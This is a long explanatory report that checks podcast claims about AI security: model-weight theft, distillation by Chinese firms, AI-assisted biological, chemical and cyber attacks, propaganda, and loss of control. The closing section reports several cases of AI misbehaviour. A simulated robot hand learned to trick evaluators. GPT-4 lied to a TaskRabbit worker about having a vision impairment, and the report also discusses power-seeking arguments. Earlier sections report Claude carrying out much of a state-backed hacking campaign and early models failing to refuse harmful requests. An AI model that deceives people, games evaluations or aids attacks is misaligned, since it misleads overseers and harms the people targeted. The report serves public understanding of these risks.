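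Other organisations have proposed similar help without making it compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) asked the White House to support work on SL5 and to consider limited antitrust exemptions, so that competing labs could solve security problems together and share the benefits. The institute had set up a task force to prepare the designs and prototypes, so that a lab could introduce SL5 within one to three months of deciding to. That would make security cheaper, but the decision would remain with the lab, and one that feared losing ground could still put it off.

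### What thieves are known to have taken

The first important case became public in July 2024, two months after the Rogan interview, when The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

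The hacker took know-how, and there is no sign that model weights were taken or that China was involved. The episode still supports the brothers in one respect, because a leading lab had kept a serious intrusion quiet for more than a year. The lack of public reports in early 2024 was therefore weak evidence that nothing had happened. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him but denied that his warning was the reason.

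In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of being based in China had emailed malicious software to its employees. OpenAI said its defences had blocked the emails sent to work accounts. The attackers may have been after something other than model weights, but hackers often break into an employee's computer first in order to reach more valuable systems.

#### The case of Linwei Ding

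The clearest proven theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen working there as a software engineer, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The FBI arrested him in March 2024, the month Gladstone published its plan.

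The documents Ding took contained trade secrets about the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains its models. They could have helped somebody build a similar data centre, but they did not include any model's weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them with the intention or knowledge that a foreign government would benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application for a talent programme sponsored by the city of Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China obtain world-class computing power.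 The judge upheld the theft convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Ding is appealing.

The State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions in October 2026 on Ding's company and four others, all part of a Beijing investment group that backs young technology firms. It acted under a law that targets foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets. Beijing strongly objected, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The department does not have to prove its case to a jury, so the sanctions do not revive the espionage charges.

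Ding's case supports what the brothers said about security. One employee, acting alone and without much skill, copied confidential files for almost a year at a company with far more security experience than any start-up. The case also shows why "China is stealing" can be a misleading summary. An engineer who wants to get rich in Shanghai is a different problem from an intelligence service, and the court found no adequate proof that Ding was connected to one.

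#### Copying through outputs

The largest accusations against Chinese companies are about distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

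The American labs do not offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly bought access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide the customer's identity. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. When a lab blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. The agencies say MiniMax also tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

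In distillation, the weights never leave the American company. Training another model on enough of the original's answers can pass on some of its skill, particularly if the answers include the original's step-by-step reasoning. The copier ends up with a different model, usually weaker in at least some respects, and still needs its own chips and engineers. Copying a model this way breaks the American companies' terms of use, but distillation itself is a normal technique that labs often use to make smaller versions of their own models.

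It is harder to say how much of China's progress came from copying. The agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. But "billions of tokens" is a small share of the text used to train a large model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Copied answers could not have replaced the ordinary text from which a model learns language and facts, but they could have made a big difference in the last stages of training, where a small number of very good examples can teach a model to reason or write code.

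Some details in the warning are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, so the agencies may have been thinking of newer versions, but it could not have used GPT-5 to train the original R1, which it published in January 2025. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about the agencies' claim that copying was central, but they do not refute the whole accusation, and the American labs have records of who used their models.

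Stopping this copying will be difficult. The agencies advised American companies to look for accounts with unusually heavy use, share what they learn with one another, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct copying may be fairly simple to block, but a Chinese company can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. China threatened countermeasures if America tried to restrict Chinese models. Better security for the weights, which the brothers and RAND wanted, would not prevent either kind of copying.

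#### The intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages among the information exposed there.

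Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for outside security researchers. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

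China had nothing to do with this, and no weights were involved. The outcome is mildly reassuring, because it is what a company would hope for if it kept its models separate from its office software. But internal messages at an AI company can contain the kind of know-how that the OpenAI hacker took in 2023. The speed is also a bad sign. RAND based its levels on the assumption that sophisticated attacks need skilled people, who are scarce. If AI agents can do more of the work, criminals may soon be able to attempt what only a state could do in 2024.

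### Other explanations for China's progress

RAND points to one definite leak of a leading model's weights and a second that may qualify. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody put it on the internet within about a week. Meta soon began publishing its models anyway. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company said a customer's employee had leaked it. Neither leak was the work of a foreign state.

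No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that no theft occurred than it would be for most crimes. Many of RAND's national-security experts said that the great majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders usually go undetected for years. The American government also has reasons to keep such a theft secret. But by September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI were willing to accuse six Chinese companies by name, and the summary of their warning does not accuse anyone of stealing weights.

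China's progress can be explained without such a theft. Chinese labs employ many excellent researchers, who could read American papers and download the models that American companies gave away. They have also made their own discoveries. In May 2024, the month the brothers spoke to Rogan, DeepSeek published a method for compressing the intermediate results that a language model stores while processing text. DeepSeek reported that its new model needed 93 per cent less memory for these results than its previous one. Western researchers have since studied and reused several of DeepSeek's techniques, including a way to train models to reason with less computing power.

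DeepSeek also disputes the accusation of copying. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's answers, although the web pages it used contained some. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because chatbot answers are all over the internet and a model may pick up some of OpenAI's phrasing even if nobody set out to copy it. Anyone can test the published methods, though, and they work. China's progress most likely comes from a mixture of original research, legitimate borrowing and a good deal of copying from American models' outputs, in proportions that nobody outside the companies can measure.

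### The danger of suspecting the wrong people

Warnings about Chinese spies can easily lead people to suspect Chinese employees, on whom American AI depends heavily. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

Screening researchers by origin would catch very few spies. Suppose a company employs a thousand Chinese-born researchers, one of whom is a spy. Its investigators would detect the spy nine times out of ten, but would also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. They would probably identify the spy along with about fifty innocent people, so each suspect would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being the spy. Many of the innocent suspects would lose their jobs or leave.

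America tried something like this in 2018, when the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that came to include many academics accused of hiding links to Chinese institutions. Several of the best-known cases collapsed, and in 2022 the department dropped the programme's name, conceding that it had created a perception of bias. In an earlier and more damaging case, the government accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies in the 1950s, held him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

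The risk from insiders is still real, as Ding showed, and RAND's experts generally agreed that companies should try seriously to reduce it. Most of the measures RAND recommends do not depend on where an employee was born. Software that makes weights hard to copy and a rule requiring several people to approve sensitive access protect a company just as well from an American in debt as from a foreign agent. They also protect honest employees with relatives in China, because threatening someone is less useful if that person cannot get the weights without help.

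### What the labs have promised

The labs' public commitments have improved since the interview. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies for managing the most severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies, and eleven of the policies included measures to protect model weights, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The eleven companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The exception was Naver, a South Korean company.

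Under most of these policies, a company promises stronger security once tests show that a model could do something dangerous, such as help somebody make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels to describe how much protection it recommends for each dangerous ability. Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025 with its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It said that the new measures were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state programmes, which were the attackers that worried the brothers most.

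METR's count covers promises and doesn't show whether companies have kept them. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so the promises are no longer purely voluntary. This partly meets the brothers' request for a legal minimum, but each company still decides how strong its own security should be.

Work on SL5, the highest level, has continued outside the government. Researchers behind the RAND study call for a national "sprint" to reach it in a proposal published by the think tank IFP. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of detailed requirements for AI data centres, appeared in 2026. It aims for a standard that labs can update easily and that reduces researchers' productivity as little as possible, because a lab in a race is unlikely to adopt one that slows it down.

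## The warning that AI will be used as a weapon

A stolen AI model is a danger to the public mainly because of what the thief could do with it. Harris and colleagues call this weaponization risk, which includes biological, chemical and cyber attacks, as well as swarms of robots. They describe such risks as "WMD-like" or "WMD-enabling" (WMD stands for weapons of mass destruction). "WMD-enabling" seems to mean that AI helps somebody make a known weapon, such as a pathogen, and "WMD-like" that an attack with the AI itself does damage on that scale. They also compare the arrival of advanced AI to "the introduction of nuclear weapons".

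Their sources for the comparison with such weapons include two forecasts with dates. In August 2022 Jack Clark of Anthropic thought much worse malware was "probably 1-2 years away". In July 2023 his colleague Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that most people can't carry out a large biological attack because they lack the knowledge, and that AI might supply it within two or three years. Both dates have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked.

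### Help for experts and help for beginners

Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with AI than without it. AI may help an expert work faster, while it may let a beginner do something they could not do before. This difference greatly affects the size of the risk.

Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to make some weapon and one person in a million would want to use it. On average, 0.01 people would have both the skill and the wish, so most likely nobody would. If AI makes the experts ten times faster, the average is still 0.01. If it gives the skill to ten million people, the average rises to ten. The numbers are invented, and malice is not spread so evenly, but the example shows why biosecurity researchers worry so much about beginners.

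Speed matters more when an attacker can repeat the attack. A hacker who works ten times faster can break into more companies in a week, and each break-in does separate damage. Even modest help from AI can therefore let skilled hackers do a lot more harm. In biology, the greater worry is that AI could make more people capable of carrying out an attack.

### What Rogan's listeners heard

The brothers told Rogan about mass manipulation on social media, automated cyberattacks and early signs that AI could help with biological weapons. They also argued that every useful ability AI gains increases the harm a malicious user can do.

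The Gladstone founders said the early signs in biology were already there. Their example of mass manipulation, in which somebody uses AI to promote a position on Taiwan, illustrated what a government could do rather than a known campaign. Their argument about useful abilities was mostly a forecast, since its strength depends on how capable later models become.

Automated cyberattacks were already partly possible by the time of the interview, though nobody had publicly documented a large one run mainly by AI. A month earlier, researchers at the University of Illinois had reported that GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known software flaws by itself when given the published description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions.

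### Biological weapons

The public evidence in May 2024 was thin, so "early signs" was a fair description only if listeners understood that the signs were preliminary. That January, OpenAI had published an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students planned steps towards a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND had also found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without language models.

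#### The trial with 153 novices

The best test so far is a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for the virus. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use a chatbot.

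A computer assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had arranged for the companies' safety filters to be off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, and succeeded about six days sooner. More of its members also got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

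So few people in either group finished that the null result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. Specialists and practised forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to succeed. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a huge effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate effect is still possible and would matter to a security agency.

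Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument, which is harder to explain in text. The AI users also lost confidence in the models over the weeks, while people without access grew more convinced that a chatbot would have helped them.

#### Is skill still the bottleneck?

Sceptics say the trial supports an old argument that information is only a small part of making a weapon. An attacker also has to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, learn techniques that written instructions convey badly, and keep a group of people working in secret. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks failed. Almost everyone in the trial failed too, although they had an easier task than a terrorist would, with a working laboratory and a project already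 divided into separate tasks.

Beginners do much better on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without a biology background difficult questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The samples were small, with ten people on the written tasks and 47 on the programming ones. Still, the gap between this result and the laboratory trial suggests that a lack of practical skill held people back in the laboratory.

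A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine one task's planning step, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original researchers counted 56 people as getting this step right, of whom 12 (21 per cent) then completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. If so, 41 per cent of the people with a sound plan succeeded at the lab work. Bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

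The 41 per cent may be too high, because the people who found a good plan were probably also the more careful ones. But the new analysis shows that some of the trouble came from wrong answers, so more accurate models should help more than they would if the only problem were a lack of hands-on skill. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. They work for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff also took part in the reanalysis and the computer-based study, so it would be valuable for another group to repeat the laboratory trial with current models.

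*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-6.2 Astra also included a simulation of how much of a laboratory procedure, using harmless organisms, the model could carry out alone. A simulation leaves out practical problems such as spilled samples and broken equipment. But if laboratories automate more of their work, the sceptics' point about untrained people will be somewhat weaker.

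#### What the developers decided

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for the laboratory trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called them precautionary, because the model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer rule out the danger. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a beginner to build a weapon, and the trial suggests that models of that generation mostly would not.

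Newer models have not brought a sudden jump either. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". SecureBio's most worrying finding was that, with the outer filters off, an early version of the model seldom refused requests to get around the checks meant to stop dangerous orders. A stolen copy would lack those filters, leaving only the model's own refusals. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests, and every version with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

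Most of these tests involve beginners, but the first suspicious cases to become public involved trained people. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases from the previous months in which researchers had used Claude for work that might have supported biological weapons. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users hid the purpose of their research and got around regional restrictions, and that some of the work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because work that leads to a vaccine can look the same.

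Amodei's forecast has therefore not clearly come true. Current models help beginners with the intellectual part of the work, but no published experiment shows that they enable many more people to carry out a large attack. The comparison with weapons of mass destruction still fits biology, because a contagious pathogen could kill on that scale and AI might remove one of the obstacles to making it. The term "WMD-enabling" is accurate as long as readers don't take it to mean that AI has already enabled such a weapon.

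### Chemical weapons

The best-known demonstration in chemistry is older than ChatGPT. A 2022 paper describes how researchers at a small drug company took software that normally avoided toxic molecules and set it to look for them instead. It suggested 40,000 in six hours, though the researchers made none of them. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) retells the episode and reports that many scientists nevertheless consider current safeguards sufficient.

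A list of molecules does little to help a chemical attacker, since the poisons that armies used in the twentieth century are already well known. Making and spreading them safely is much harder than identifying them. Aum Shinrikyo spent heavily on producing sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Language models might help with the practical work in other ways. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models had knowingly supported chemical weapon development "in small ways". The models failed to refuse in a test, and no attacker gained anything from it. International law treats chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction,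 but poison does not spread from person to person, so an individual with AI would find it very hard to kill as many people this way as a pandemic could.

### Cyberattacks

The brothers' warning about automated cyberattacks has come true. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it later attributed, with high confidence, to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers used Claude "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves", according to the company's account in Fortune (2025). They targeted about thirty organisations and breached a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions.

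Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down, sometimes claiming to have found passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account. The campaign came about a year after the period in Clark's 2022 forecast ended, though he had been writing about malware in general, not a single operation.

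A method that a state-linked group used in 2025 was common a year later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes technical evidence that other defenders can use. Anthropic found the same method among all the types of attacker it investigated, and free software now reproduces much of it.

A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran on stolen access keys, so the activist paid nothing for it. The activist took about 140,000 records from one political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates. The group's AI agents searched security products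 around the clock for undiscovered flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Criminals linked to a gang called ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

Anthropic's cases support the claim that AI let a few people with at least some skill do what would once have taken a larger team. This is more modest than its conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The undergraduates were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. The activist built specialised tools, though with Claude's help. A third operation, against Ukrainian and other European targets, appears to have been the work of Russian intelligence. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, and it had no comparison group to show how far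 the same attackers would have got without Claude.

Controlled tests also show that AI models are getting better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. These tests take place in prepared environments without real defenders, so the success rates would be lower against a well-protected company. But the attackers in the September 2026 cases did not use Anthropic's most capable models. For hacking, the argument that tests of older systems understate the danger is clearly right.

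"Weapon of mass destruction" is still a poor description of these attacks. The attackers stole records, spied on governments and extorted money, but no deaths have been reported. The costliest cyberattack on record, the Russian malware NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, far less than the hundreds of billions in Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. An attack on power or water supplies could be deadly, but most victims of a cyberattack can eventually repair their systems. The danger comes more from thousands of smaller attacks than from one huge one, and a government that prepared mainly for the huge one could miss the others.

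### Mass manipulation

The Action Plan's summary does not list propaganda among the weapons, so Rogan's listeners heard about a danger less central to the written case. Propaganda was still a good example. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described AI tools for profiling people and sending them tailored propaganda. The documents indicated that the company had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building a network of fake accounts.

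Such campaigns don't necessarily change anybody's mind. Days after the interview, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models to write posts and comments. The operators could produce more text this way, but none of the operations gained a meaningfully larger audience. In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO reported Anthropic's findings that state-sponsored groups were still using Claude for propaganda. Their continued use suggests they find AI useful, perhaps only because it is cheap.

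Experiments show larger effects when people talk to a model. In a study of 900 people by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated strangers online. When it was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. This supports the fear of propaganda tailored to each reader.

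A much larger study gives less support to that fear. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science* in December 2025, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 different models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it to use particular methods raised it by up to 27 per cent. Giving people many factual claims worked best, and the more persuasive models also made more false ones. Over a third of one model's effect remained a month later.

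The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention, unlike someone scrolling past a post from an unknown account. To achieve similar results, a government would have to get many people into long conversations, which is hard on a social network but much easier for whoever controls a popular chatbot. A company or state could change what a chatbot tells its users about Taiwan without creating any fake accounts. This kind of influence could do lasting harm to a democracy, but it does not kill people, and comparing it to weapons of mass destruction does not help anyone understand it.

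### Swarms of robots

Robot swarms are the Action Plan's closest example to an ordinary weapon. Ukraine and Russia have used enormous numbers of drones, most flown by human pilots. By 2025 Ukrainian units were also using software that lets a group of drones, usually three and occasionally as many as eight, divide up an attack among themselves.

A pilot can fly only one or two drones, so the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. If software removes that limit, one person could in principle direct thousands of armed drones, which is why some AI researchers have called such swarms a weapon of mass destruction. The argument is sound for a future swarm that can recognise people and choose whom to kill. Eight drones are far from that, and an attacker would still have to buy, arm and transport thousands more. Armies are more likely than terrorists to build such a swarm first.

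### The harm in useful abilities

The brothers claim that every useful ability increases the harm a malicious user can do. This is hard to deny if it means only that abilities have more than one use, since software that finds flaws for a company's defenders can also find them for a thief. But the net effect depends on who uses the ability first and how quickly the other side can respond. Responses are usually much faster in computing than in biology.

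Jeremie Harris gave Time a reason for people who like AI to take the danger seriously. He feared a catastrophe that "completely shuts down AI research for everybody", so that nobody would get the benefits. Precautions can also prevent people from getting some of those benefits. When Anthropic could not tell vaccine research from weapons research, it banned the accounts, and some of the scientists who lost access may have been doing work that would protect people from an attack.

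## The examples of AI escaping control, checked against their sources

Rogan and the brothers spent much of the interview on loss of control, where the AI system itself is the problem and banning a suspicious user does not help. The brothers illustrated it with five stories about AI models. Four come from published experiments or a public post, and the brothers got the main events right but some details wrong. The fifth, about models that complain of suffering, combines a published finding with a claim that outsiders cannot check.

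### The argument in four steps

The argument starts with scaling, which makes models better at whatever their training has led them to do.

The second step is about what training rewards. A developer cannot turn "be honest and useful" into a number, so it rewards something it can measure, such as the approval of people who rate the answers. A system can sometimes earn the reward without doing what the developer intended.

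In the third step, the system learns a different goal even though the reward was correct. Researchers use "goal" loosely to mean an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably leads to. If two things always occur together in training, the system may learn to pursue either one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this with evolution, which favoured people who left descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

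The last step is that most goals are easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which an AI assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the whole planet into computers. The AI would use people as raw material without having anything against them.

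Few people now dispute the first step. Somebody who accepted it and gave each of the other three an even chance, assuming the steps before it held, would put the chance that the whole argument is right at one in eight. That is low enough for a reasonable person to doubt that the disaster will happen, but very high for one that nobody could reverse.

### The robot hand

The robot hand story illustrates the second step. It comes from a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind, whose researchers included Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

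OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train a program without writing an exact formula for success. The program begins by moving at random. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that looks closer to the desired behaviour. The software works out a reward formula that would explain the person's choices, and the program practises to score well by that formula. The software then shows the person more pairs of clips, mainly those where its prediction of the person's choice is least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour.

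In another task, a simulated hand had to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human judges see depth.

Some of the hand's movements happened to look right from the camera's angle, people approved of them, and training made them more frequent. OpenAI described this as a policy that can "trick the evaluators", but the hand did not need a plan to deceive anyone. This is good evidence that a system can learn to appear to succeed at a task without doing it.

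The example is old but still matters because OpenAI later used a version of the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred. White lines were enough to fix the problem with the hand because the researchers could see what had gone wrong. But someone rating a long legal analysis or a large computer program may not notice a mistake.

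### The coin

The brothers also told Rogan about a game character that ran to where a coin used to be. In the game, CoinRun, the character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play it, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When they then put the coin in random places, the character generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

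The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from a plain loss of skill. The character still jumped over obstacles competently, but did so on the way to the wrong place. Their formal test compares two explanations of a path τ through the level. One is that the program is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a fixed routine without any aim. A program has misgeneralized if it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

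p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

so that its path is more probable on the first explanation than on the second.

In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the new levels, while a baseline program collected it in 55.50 per cent. The coin often lay in the character's path, so a program could collect it without aiming for it. The first program's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

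The failure was also easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the program became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find them anywhere.

This is arguably an ordinary problem with the training data, but the researchers knew which two things they had always put together, whereas the developer of a language model has to guess. Training scores do not reveal the problem, because a program that goes for the coin gets the same score as one that heads right. In another of the 2021 experiments, a program learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape, which its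 training scores could not have shown.

In the experiment closest to the last step of the argument, a program earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. This apparent hoarding was more likely a habit left over from training than a strategy, which suggests that a system could gather more than it needs without having worked out that resources are useful.

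### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI made this story public when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had given early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. The team wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources without help.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document released with the model, briefly summarizes one test. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

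The summary leaves out most of what the researchers did. According to ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, they told GPT-4 in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and wanted to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. The prompt also included the instruction "Your task is to hire a human to make a 2Captcha account for you". The researchers also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no web browser, so a researcher typed and clicked as it instructed, then described the screen to it in text.

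GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker soon set up the account. The login page then asked for another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 proposed giving the job to a copy of itself, which would have had the same trouble with images. A researcher deleted that idea and wrote instead that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. In response, GPT-4 sent the worker a screenshot. After another puzzle appeared, the worker asked GPT-4, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot.

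| Part of the story | Who decided it |
|---|---|
| Hiring a person | The researchers, in the prompt |
| Wording and price of the job | GPT-4 |
| Using the website | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Going back to the worker for more help | A researcher, who rewrote GPT-4's reasoning |
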